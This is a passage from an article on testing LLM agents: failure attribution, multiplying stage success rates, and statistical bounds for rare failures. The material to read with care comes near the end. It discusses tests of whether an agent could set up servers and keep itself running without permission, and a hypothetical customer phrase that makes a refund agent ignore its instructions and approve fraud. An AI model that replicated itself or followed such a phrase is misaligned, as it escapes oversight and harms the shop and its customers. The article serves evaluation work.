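The Who&When logs contain each agent's outputs but not all of its inputs. Suppose the refund agent's log shows only that it opened last year's order. The agent chose badly if the search returned both orders, but the search tool was at fault if it returned only the old one. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, a developer cannot reliably identify the faulty step from outputs alone.

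The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failures from three systems, one of which is a single programming agent. A program between each system and its language model recorded every prompt, reply and tool result. For the single agent, the judge names a responsible component, such as planning or tool use, instead of an agent.

With only the outputs, a GPT-4o judge that could look up parts of the log found the right step in 17% of failures and the right agent or component in 54%. With the full record, these rates rose to 30% and 66%. In both cases, the judge knew the correct result of the task. Without the correct result, step accuracy was 26%. A sandbox tester usually has the correct result, because the expected database is part of the test.

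The researchers then let the judge rerun parts of the task. It proposed up to three candidate steps, corrected each one and checked whether the problem came back in the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They did not continue the runs to the end because many failures had deeper causes in the system's design, and correcting one step often could not guarantee success. Under the Who&When definition, some of those runs may have no decisive error.

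Early mistakes were the hardest to find in the hand-designed team's runs. The judge found the faulty step in 8% of cases when it was in the first third of the run, 19% when it was in the middle third, and 52% when it was in the last. Early mistakes often cause no visible trouble until much later, and testers most need help with those cases.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Methods score much higher on runs in which researchers planted the error themselves. *Who&When Pro*, the successor to the first benchmark, contains 12,326 such runs. To make each one, researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to some point, inserted an error and let the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the runs that then failed. The label for the faulty step is therefore far more certain than an expert's estimate, and every run is guaranteed to have at least one responsible step, though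 Deng and colleagues note that some runs have several accepted answers.

DeFA found the faulty step in 80.3% of 300 text-based runs. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small model to rank steps by their wording. Their method found the faulty step in 90.9% of all 6,257 text-based runs, but in only 27.1% of TraceElephant's natural failures. They trained the model separately for each benchmark, so part of the gap may come from having far fewer natural failures to learn from.

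Planted errors may also be easier to spot because of how they are worded. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without comparing it with the other steps. It should be unable to tell, for example, that an agent has claimed to hold a book it never found. Yet it identified the planted error in 95–100% of the runs from two of the systems in *Who&When Pro*.

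In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped immediately after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, a side effect of how the error was inserted. Judges trained on these runs scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9. RecordRoute also scores each step mainly from that step's text, so some of its 90.9% may depend on similar clues.

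Planted errors can change which method looks better. On AFTraj, a collection of planted and natural errors, the one-step classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%, respectively. They tied at 50.3% overall only because of the proportions of each type of error in the collection. Most of the natural failures also came from a different kind of task, which may explain part of the difference.

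A model trained on one collection of logs does not transfer well to another. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran et al., 2026) trained a small model that represents the order of the steps and the exchanges between agents as a network. The model identified the faulty step with 63.3% accuracy on TracerTraj, whose makers used replays and planted faults to create the labels, but with only 20.1% accuracy on Who&When without further training. Even so, giving its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised that model's step accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

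| Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (natural) | DeFA, from Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant (natural, full record) | Judge with reruns, from Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| TracerTraj (replays and planted faults) | ASCon, from Jiang and colleagues | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| *Who&When Pro*, 300 runs (planted) | DeFA, from Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

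The first two rows are the better guide for a shop, because its agent will make its own mistakes. The TraceElephant figure would probably be higher with a newer model than GPT-4o. Even so, a developer who relied only on the top answer would start at the wrong step in about half of the Who&When cases.

### When several steps share the blame

These scores all depend on the label being right, and experts often disagree about it. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experienced engineers independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three engineers, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One reason is that people have different ideas of a good run. An engineer who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame the decision to write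 code, while another will accept that decision and blame a later bug.

According to In and colleagues, scores on earlier benchmarks were low because the benchmarks required a single answer, not because the judges were weak. This is probably only part of the explanation. Asking people to mark every contributing step tends to produce more disagreement than asking for one. Chen and colleagues had three annotators each name a single step using the full record, and their first-round agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is moderate agreement, so the choice of step is neither arbitrary nor obvious. Better models and methods have also raised scores on Who&When without any change to its labels.

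One alternative is to report several steps. The ranking used by In and colleagues orders steps by how many engineers marked them. Model judges read the log repeatedly, and their ranking orders steps by how many readings marked them. Combining models from different companies matched the engineers' ranking better than asking one model three times. *SIRCA* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of causes, with a final stage that picks a single step only when a benchmark requires one.

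Naming a set of causes works for the refund run with the wrong account and the wrong amount, because both errors need fixing. It also works for the run in which the agent picked the wrong account and then ignored the mismatched email address. Correcting either step would have prevented that failure, but a rule that always selects the earliest step as the cause would hide the broken safeguard.

It is therefore much easier to identify the stage where an agent fails than the single action that caused the failure. The shop can check whether the payment record contains the right refund, but the choice of a faulty step depends partly on how a faulty step is defined and on who reads the log. Uncertain answers are more useful when the shop collects them over many failures. If the judge lists the name search as a possible faulty step in 40 of 100 failed runs, the search deserves attention even if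 the judge was wrong about several of them.

The shop can also test a suspected action directly, as with the rescue messages described earlier. Starting from a saved copy of the run, it can correct the action and let the agent finish, perhaps 20 times. It also needs 20 runs from the same point with the mistake left in, because the agent may sometimes recover by itself. If 17 of the corrected runs succeed and only 2 of the others do, the mistake mattered a great deal. If only 9 of the corrected runs succeed, compared with 2 of the others, correcting the mistake helps, but something later in the run also needs repair.

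## Estimating success on the whole task from its parts

Before the shop deploys the refund agent, it needs to know what share of requests the agent will handle correctly from start to finish. Multiplying the success rates for the five stages gives this share only if each rate describes the agent's performance from the states it actually reaches.

### The chain rule

Let $S_i$ mean that stage $i$ succeeds. The probability that the first two stages both succeed is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given that the first succeeded. Extending this to $n$ stages gives the chain rule:

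$$\Pr(S_1, \dots, S_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i, \qquad q_i = \Pr(S_i \mid S_1, \dots, S_{i-1})$$

The rule holds even if the stages are not independent. If each of the five $q_i$ is 0.95, the product is $0.95^5 \approx 0.774$, so the agent fails about 23% of requests.

The difficulty is in measuring $q_i$, which is an average over the states that earlier stages leave behind. If $s$ is a state in which stage $i$ can start, then

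$$q_i = \sum_s \Pr(s \mid S_1, \dots, S_{i-1}) \, \Pr(S_i \mid s)$$

A stage test replaces the first factor with the tester's mix of prepared states. The test still gives the right $q_i$ if that mix matches the real one, or if the agent is equally likely to succeed from every state. The transport assumption is that one of these conditions roughly holds, or that any error is conservative.

The labyrinth guarantee doesn't depend on the real mix of starting states, because it requires a minimum success rate from every starting state. Nobody can measure that minimum for the refund agent. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a similar bound for language models, with the same requirement.

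### A poor handoff that still passes

Suppose all five stage tests give 95%. In the live shop, the agent usually finds the order directly. In 30% of the runs that pass this stage, however, it first opens three other kettle orders, and their prices stay in its context. From a tidy history it approves the right amount 95% of the time. After the detour it does so only 60% of the time, because it sometimes uses a price from the wrong order. The policy check then has

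$$q_3 = 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.845$$

If the other stages are unaffected, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.95^4 \times 0.845 \approx 0.69$, not 0.77. Each stage test was correct for the states the tester prepared, but those states had only tidy histories, and the checkpoint "order found" also accepts untidy ones.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, measured the effect of a bad handoff directly. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and paused an agent just after it had changed a database. They then varied two things: whether the change had really taken effect, and whether the tool's receipt in the agent's history reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there. These are the shares of runs that completed the whole task:

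| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change took effect | 49% | 38% |
| The change did not take effect | 28% | 45% |

A checkpoint that relied on the receipt would pass both cases in the left-hand column, but the agent is much less likely to finish the task in one of them. When the receipt correctly shows a failure, the agent can retry the change.

The researchers had to create this mismatch in AppWorld because all 72 successful changes in their original runs had taken effect. It arose naturally in AgentCE-Bench, their other environment, where agents fill in a grid such as a weekly meal plan. Agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 runs finished, and 393 of those contained a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set.

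Mistakes in one stage can also affect several later ones. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives the example of a tax agent with five required subtasks, where one wrong classification can bias its decisions on jurisdiction, rate and exemption. Testers can reduce these problems by starting each stage test from saved runs, drawn at random from those that passed the previous stage. The tests then include untidy histories about as often as the agent produces them.

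### Recovery and other routes

Multiplying the stage rates can also underestimate success on the whole task. The product is the probability that every stage succeeds, but the customer only needs the right refund. If the agent misses each checkpoint 5% of the time and later repairs half of its misses, the chance of an unrepaired miss is 2.5% per stage, and the whole task succeeds with probability $0.975^5 \approx 0.88$.

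Recovery matters even more in long tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is clean, contains an error, or has failed for good. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03. A run with an error fails for good with probability 0.05 and recovers with probability $r$. Only about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps if $r$ is zero, compared with about 60% if $r$ is 0.25.

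Real agents often miss the chance to recover. Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly from the Who&When dataset. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover in general.

The product also counts a run as a failure if the agent reaches the right refund by a route that skips a checkpoint.

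### The milestone method

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind multiplied stage rates in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They wanted to estimate a model's chance of completing a dangerous task that it might manage only once in hundreds of attempts. When full runs produced no successes, they used the milestone method:

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must complete in a fixed order.
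2. For each milestone, start the agent as if it had already completed the earlier ones, using a solution written by a person.
3. Run the agent repeatedly and record how often it completes the milestone.
4. Multiply the success rates.

The method gives a more precise estimate than full runs do. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent completes each 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task 1% of the time. A hundred full runs have a 37% chance of producing no successes, and the standard error of the estimate is 1 percentage point. A hundred runs of each milestone use about the same resources in total, since each run covers only part of the task, and reduce the standard error to 0.43 points.

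Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, proved that the milestone method almost always reduces the variance when its assumptions hold. With $N$ full runs, or $N$ runs per milestone, the variance divided by the square of the true success rate $p$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) \text{ for full runs} \qquad \text{and about} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(\frac{1}{p_i} - 1\right) \text{ for milestones}$$

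The second expression is never larger than the first, because $1/p$ is the product of the $1/p_i$. But multiplying stage rates gives a much more precise estimate only when success on the whole task is rare. For five stages that each succeed 95% of the time, a hundred full runs give a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, and a hundred runs of each stage give 4.0.

Højmark and colleagues then tested the method on ten tasks that involved using a command line, running Python code, and solving logic and mathematics problems. The agents used GPT-4o or, for some easier tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each task had two to eight milestones, and the researchers chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which favours the method. They ran each full task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. Each milestone run started from a randomly chosen successful run of the previous milestone.

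They graded the full runs in two ways. Strict grading required the agent to submit the right result at every milestone, in order. Outcome grading counted only the final answer.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it and change it again | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Work out who failed to give a present | 31.7% | 38% | 48% |
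| Follow puzzles through a series of folders | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95.2% | 96% | 96% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44.4% | 46.1% | 58.2% |

Under strict grading, the success rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. Under outcome grading, every milestone estimate was too low, and seven of the ten success rates fell outside the interval. Some of these misses were small enough that they could be due to chance, since 100 full runs also leave some uncertainty about the true rate. Gaps of 35 to 40 percentage points, as in the freon and folder tasks, are far too large to be chance.

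Both gradings used the same runs, so the difference between 46.1% and 58.2% comes entirely from runs that missed a milestone but still ended with the right answer. In one task, the milestone was a speed in kilometres per hour, but the agent worked in marathons per hour. The method assumes that every successful run passes every milestone in the given order. When that is false, the product leaves out some successes and underestimates the true rate.

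The method also assumes that the prepared states are representative. If they aren't, the estimate can be too high or too low. In the program-changing task, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their work was poor. Continuing from those runs gave the estimate of 0.1%, below the strict success rate of 1%. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%.

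Phuong and colleagues had another fallback for milestones that the agent never completed. At each step, an expert read the model's possible replies from most to least probable and chose the first useful one. If this was reply number $i$, they multiplied the estimate by $1/(i(i+1))$. This halves the estimate at every step even when the expert always chooses the first reply. On the doubling task, which has eight milestones, the method gave an estimated success rate of 0.4% for an agent that succeeded 96% of the time.

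*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a larger and more recent comparison, also found that the product of the subtask success rates was too low. It gave 19 models simulated software tasks, such as renewing an expired login and retrieving a record. The models attempted each subtask alone and in chains of up to 20. The product was close to the actual success rate for chains of two (84.3% predicted, 84.4% achieved) but well below it for chains of 20 (41.4% predicted, 74.4% achieved). These figures exclude two simulated environments whose 20-subtask chains no model completed. Including them lowers the actual success rate on chains of 20 to 61%.

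Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain's score depends on the last subtask and the earlier results it needs, so an agent can skip some of the intermediate work. Wan and colleagues also think success is correlated within a world, so a model that completes the early subtasks tends to complete the later ones. In 77% of the failed 20-subtask runs, the agent had put the system into the right state but submitted a wrong or incomplete answer. Almost all of these runs came from two of the nine worlds.

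These results suggest that the shop should measure overall success with end-to-end tests and use stage tests to find faults. Multiplying the stage success rates still gives a useful figure for comparison. If that figure is 77% and end-to-end success is 69%, bad handoffs between stages are a likely cause of the gap. If end-to-end success is 88% instead, the agent is probably recovering from mistakes or skipping stages it doesn't need.

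### Errors that make later errors likelier

Multiplying the success rates from stage tests also gives a misleading estimate if an agent's own mistakes make it worse at later steps, because each stage test starts with a fresh history. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a list of words, each paired with a number. It then received one word per turn and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total.

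Most models were almost perfect on the first turn but became less accurate as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have done so in 86% of them.

To test whether a longer context explained the decline, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. The models did worse as the share of errors in the history increased. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect with a correct history but also got worse when it contained errors.

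Models trained to reason before answering behaved differently. With this "thinking" switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This makes the earlier result less worrying for current agents, most of which reason in this way, although adding numbers is very different from handling refunds.

Errors in context still affect newer models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on spatial reasoning problems after showing them earlier wrong answers. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between accuracy with and without the wrong answers was only 0.13. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 0.52. Some problems that a model could solve confidently therefore became unreliable after it saw wrong answers, and a stage test with a clean history would miss this.

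Evidence from agents that use tools is harder to interpret. According to Wang and colleagues, one early coding agent eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failure may have made later attempts less likely to succeed, or the edit may have been difficult to begin with.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) reduced this problem by comparing repeated runs of the same model on the same task, using 22 models and 108 tasks. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. After an agent called a tool that was not on the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too. Successful and failed runs looked alike in the first half and diverged only later, which suggests gradual drift. However, an off-list call is not always a mistake,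 and a sensible alternative approach may need two in a row.

One possible remedy is to hide old mistakes from the agent. Sinha and colleagues found that showing a model only its most recent turns improved its accuracy on the addition task. But in AgentCE-Bench, a mistake stays in the grid until someone corrects it. When Pakhomov and colleagues hid the mistake by rewriting the history to show the right value, the share of remaining entries that the agent got right fell from 50% to 44%. A note that truthfully described the mistake raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful content.

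### A million steps without an error

In one case, success rates for single steps did predict the result of a very long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

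Their system, MAKER, used a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini for each move. It asked for several answers to each step and accepted one when it had $k$ more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and wrong answers are independent and always agree with one another (the worst case), the probability of completing all $s$ steps is

$$\Pr(\text{no errors}) = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

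Suppose $p$ is 0.999. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. With $k = 2$ it is 35%, and with $k = 3$ it is 99.9%.

The researchers measured the model's error rate on a random sample of steps, which hardly changed as they added disks. They calculated that $k = 3$ would give at least a 95% chance of success, and the system then completed the puzzle without an error. A single success is weak evidence for a forecast of 95%, since a system with a 50% chance could also have succeeded. The voting provides better evidence, because the number of undecided steps fell from round to round at roughly the exponential rate the theory predicts.

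The errors were partly correlated, though. The first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding very long or badly formatted answers reduced these correlated errors.

The design of the task made the forecast possible. Each call received the winning strategy, the position of the disks and the last move, but none of the earlier conversation. This kept old mistakes from building up in the context and let the researchers reproduce any starting state exactly. Each step also had one right answer, so the system could compare votes automatically before it moved a disk.

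A refund is much less orderly, but the shop can copy part of this design. It could give the payment stage only the account, the order and the approved amount, so that stage's real starting states would be much closer to the prepared ones. Those details would have to be accurate, since the payment stage could no longer check them against the conversation. The shop could also have the agent work out the refund amount three times and compare the answers, as long as it pays the refund only once.

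### Easy and hard requests

Multiplying the stages' average success rates can give the wrong estimate even if no stage affects another, because some requests are harder than others. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an extreme example. Suppose two stages both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each has a success rate of one half, so the product is one quarter, but the probability that both succeed is one half.

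Now suppose that 80% of the shop's requests are easy and the refund agent never fails a stage on them. On the other 20%, it passes each stage 75% of the time. Its average success rate is 95% at every stage, and multiplying the averages gives 77%. The true rate is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.75^5 \approx 0.85$$

The shop should therefore multiply the stage rates separately for each type of request, then average the results, weighted by how common each type is. The same applies to pass^k.

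Variation between tasks also affects how much confidence a test result deserves. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate it from variation between runs of the same task. If a tester runs each of $M$ randomly chosen tasks $N$ times, the variance of the average success rate $\bar{p}$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

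Here $\rho$ is the agent's true success rate on a task, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ across tasks. Running the same tasks more times shrinks only the second term. In their example, with 20 simulated tasks and 20 runs of each, the average success rate was 48% with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave a standard error of only 2.5 points, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

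Running different requests is therefore more useful here than repeating the same ones, as it is when the shop is looking for a weak stage. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, using the 400 runs on 400 different tasks would reduce the expected standard error from about 6.8 points to 2.5. Stage tests need a similar variety of prepared states.

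## How many clean tests are needed to rule out a rare outcome

Averages and standard errors are of little use for an event the tester has never seen. Suppose the refund agent handles 300 simulated requests without paying the wrong person. The measured error rate and its estimated standard error are both zero, but the agent could still make this mistake. The shop can calculate the highest error rate that is reasonably consistent with its clean record.

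### The rule of three

If the agent pays the wrong person with probability $q$ on each request, and the requests are independent, $n$ tests in a row stay clean with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $q$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The limit is therefore about 1% after 300 clean tests and 0.1% after 3,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule for $n$ above 30 to surgeons, who might otherwise take a series of operations without complications as proof that the operation is safe.

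For other confidence levels, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ replaces the 3, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. It is about 3.7 for 97.5% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes a test of the computerised protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The system went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand at 99% confidence. The formula requires about 4,600 tests for that claim.

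The rule of three limits the underlying rate, not the number of future events. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) rejects the idea that three is also a reasonable maximum for the number of events in a future sample. If the true rate is exactly $3/n$, another $n$ requests will contain more than three events about 35% of the time.

Showing that an error rate is very low takes a huge number of tests. Suppose the shop makes 10,000 refunds a year and wants at most a 1% chance that any of them goes to the wrong person. The error rate per refund would have to be about one in a million, and showing this would take about three million clean tests. The problem is bigger for developers of widely used models. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that behaviour too rare to appear in testing can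 still occur fairly often once the public uses a model.

### Splitting a rare task into stages

Some tests are meant to show that an agent cannot do something, such as set up its own servers and keep itself running without permission. In these tests, a clean record is one where the agent always fails. If it fails 40 out of 40 complete runs, the upper limit on its chance of success is 8.8% per run at 97.5% confidence.

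Now suppose the tester divides the task into four stages and runs the agent ten times from a prepared state at the start of each. If all 40 of these shorter runs fail, the chance of completing all four stages in a row is highest, given this record, when every stage has the same success rate of 8.8%. The limit for the whole task is then

$$0.0881^4 \approx 0.00006$$

or about 1 in 16,600. This is nearly 1,500 times lower than the limit from 40 complete runs, and took less work. It is valid only if the tester may multiply the stage rates.

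Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages to estimate a rare event is an old idea called multilevel splitting. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces it to unpublished work by John von Neumann during the Manhattan Project. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 for simulations of particles passing through matter. If $s$ is a score for how close a run is to the event, and $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ are levels of that score with the event at the last one, the chain rule gives

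$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

where $L_0$ is low enough to include every run. As *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) explains, each factor can be estimated separately. The simulation starts many runs and drops those that do not reach the first level. It then copies the survivors, continues each copy with fresh random choices, and repeats this at every level.

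The splitting method restarts runs from states that the simulation reached by itself. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes saving, each time a run reaches a new level, everything the simulator needs to resume from there. The milestone method, whose estimates are often too low, starts later stages from states that a tester built. The tester may have to build these states for a dangerous task, because if the agent never completes the first stage, there are no successful runs to copy.

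### What a failed attempt erases

A deployed agent can try more than once, so the limit for a single run is not enough. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study how much one can infer about a long series of attempts from a record with no successes, and find that it depends on what the agent loses when it fails.

Let $k$ be the number of stages, $p$ the chance of passing a stage on one attempt, and $B$ the total number of attempts. An attempt is one try at one stage. The chance of completing the whole task is approximately

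$$Bp^k \;\text{ if a failure returns the agent to the start,} \qquad \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!} \;\text{ if the agent keeps its progress.}$$

In the first case the agent needs $k$ successes in a row. The streak can begin at about $B$ points, and its probability at each is $p^k$. In the second case the successes can be spread out, and there are about $B^k/k!$ ways to choose which $k$ of the $B$ attempts succeed. The approximations hold when $B$ is large, $p$ is small, and $Bp^k$ in the first case or $Bp$ in the second is small.

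With four stages, a 0.1% chance of passing each, and 100 attempts, the first formula gives a probability of one in ten billion and the second gives about four in a million. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the first probability but multiplies the second by 16.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their analysis to one of the tests by Phuong and colleagues, a four-stage task called "Implement paper". Two early Gemini models each failed all ten unaided runs at every stage. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian method and reported that the chance of success in one complete trial was below 1 in 2,700. They made no claim about repeated trials.

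Suppose a developer wants to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever completing the task. This record is enough to show that for 185 attempts if every failure returns the agent to the start, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

The first figure comes from a computer-assisted proof, but a simpler bound comes close. In $B$ attempts, a streak of four successes can begin at only $B - 3$ points, so the chance of completing the task is at most $(B-3) \times 0.0881^4$, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. When the agent keeps its progress, the worst-case chance of completing the task is the chance of at least four successes in $B$ attempts with a success rate of 8.8%. This is about 0.8% for ten attempts and 1.2% for eleven.

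Additional tests help much more when failures erase progress. The middle column uses the simpler bound:

| Failed tests at each of four stages | Attempts covered if a failure resets everything | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

For a million attempts and a target risk of 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 1,200 failed tests in the first case and 16 million in the second.

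Many tasks fall between these extremes because the agent can save its progress only at certain points. Suppose it must pass the first three stages in a row but can retry the fourth without limit. With enough attempts it will almost certainly pass the fourth, so testing it adds little. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, for rare risks and large numbers of attempts, the most efficient plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the stages that remain hard to complete.

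A real agent often keeps some progress after a failure, for example in its notes, its files or an account it has opened. A tester who cannot show that a failure erases that progress should use the lower figure. A developer can also make each failure set the agent back further by deleting its files and cancelling its passwords afterwards.

### Conditions on the deployed agent

These limits apply to a deployed agent only under three conditions:

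- The agent must pass every stage in order, with no shortcut or other route to the goal. A failure must also erase as much progress as the calculation assumes.
- Every attempt counts towards the limit $B$.
- Whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing its next stage is never higher than its success rate from the tester's prepared state.

The agent may remember earlier attempts, change its approach or get help from a user, as long as its chance of success never exceeds this cap. An agent that learns from three failures how to succeed on the fourth attempt would break the third condition.

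It is not enough for the condition to hold on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample similar to the earlier case in which one coin toss decides two stages. The agent has two attempts and keeps its progress. A hidden cause, present with probability $r$, makes every attempt succeed, and without it every attempt fails. Testing each stage afresh gives a predicted completion probability of $r^2$, but the true probability is $r$.

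The same thing could happen in the shop. Suppose a fraudster can get money only if the agent first accepts a false identity and then approves a refund that the policy forbids. One customer in a hundred knows a phrase that makes the agent ignore its instructions. If each stage were tested separately, with a new customer each time, the failure rate at each would be 1%. Multiplying the two rates suggests that fraud succeeds in one conversation in 10,000. The true rate would be one in 100, because a customer who gets past the first stage can use the same phrase to get past the second.

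More stage tests would not reveal this error, because they would measure each 1% more precisely but leave the prediction at 1 in 10,000. They also cannot check the transport assumption, which requires a comparison with states that the agent reached by itself. When the agent has failed every test, the tester has no successful run to continue for this comparison. End-to-end tests could expose the hidden cause in the shop, where fraud succeeds once in 100 conversations, but they are much less practical when the true rate is one in a million.

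Bishop and Povyakalo show what remains if the tester assumes nothing about how failures are related. They studied safety systems made of several software components, where engineers could sometimes test only one component at a time. If the system fails only when all its components fail together, then $N$ clean component tests give the limit

$$q \le \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}$$

which is the same as for $N$ clean tests of the whole system. In the worst case, one common cause makes all the components fail at once, so every component test is another chance to detect it.

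Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that a dangerous task has the same structure, with passing a stage in place of a component failure. Splitting the task therefore gives a tighter limit only if the third condition holds, which the tests cannot check. Without that condition, the 40 failed stage tests limit the chance of completing the task in one run to about 9%, not 0.006%.

### When a clean record means no harm

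One bad stage is enough to cause most ordinary safety failures. The refund agent can harm a customer by paying twice, even if it does everything else correctly. For this case, Bishop and Povyakalo show that splitting a fixed number of tests equally among $m$ components gives a limit $m$ times higher than running them all on the whole system. With 3,000 clean tests split equally among five stages, the shop gets a 95% limit of 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

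Stage tests are shorter than full runs. If each takes a fifth as long, 3,000 of them take about as much time as 600 full runs, which also give a limit of 0.5%. Splitting the task therefore saves no time here, and it adds the transport assumption. The shop should use end-to-end tests to set limits on ordinary harms.

Some harms need two lapses. The agent might pick the wrong account at the start and then overlook the mismatched email address before paying. Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example with this structure, in which the system fails if component 1 fails, or if components 2 and 3 both fail. In the shop, component 1 could be the check against paying twice, component 2 the customer search and component 3 the email comparison. The limit depends on the least-tested way for the system to fail, counting the tests of every component involved:

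| Tests of the double-payment check | Tests of the customer search | Tests of the email comparison | Least-tested way to fail | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 250 | 250 | 500 tests | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 tests | 0.3% |
| 1,500 | 750 | 750 | 1,500 tests | 0.2% |

The safeguard with no backup needs twice as many tests as each of the two that back each other up. For more complicated systems, *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2022) uses linear programming to find the best division of tests. Neither paper assumes that the components fail independently, so both methods suit an agent whose search and email check rely on the same language model.

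All these limits depend on assumptions about the tests. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 requires test cases that match real use, independent runs, a reliable way to detect failures, and more than 100 tests with no failures. A nuclear protection system can come close to meeting these requirements. It normally resets after each shutdown, so every test starts from the same state, and the right response to a simulated emergency is nearly always to shut down the reactor.

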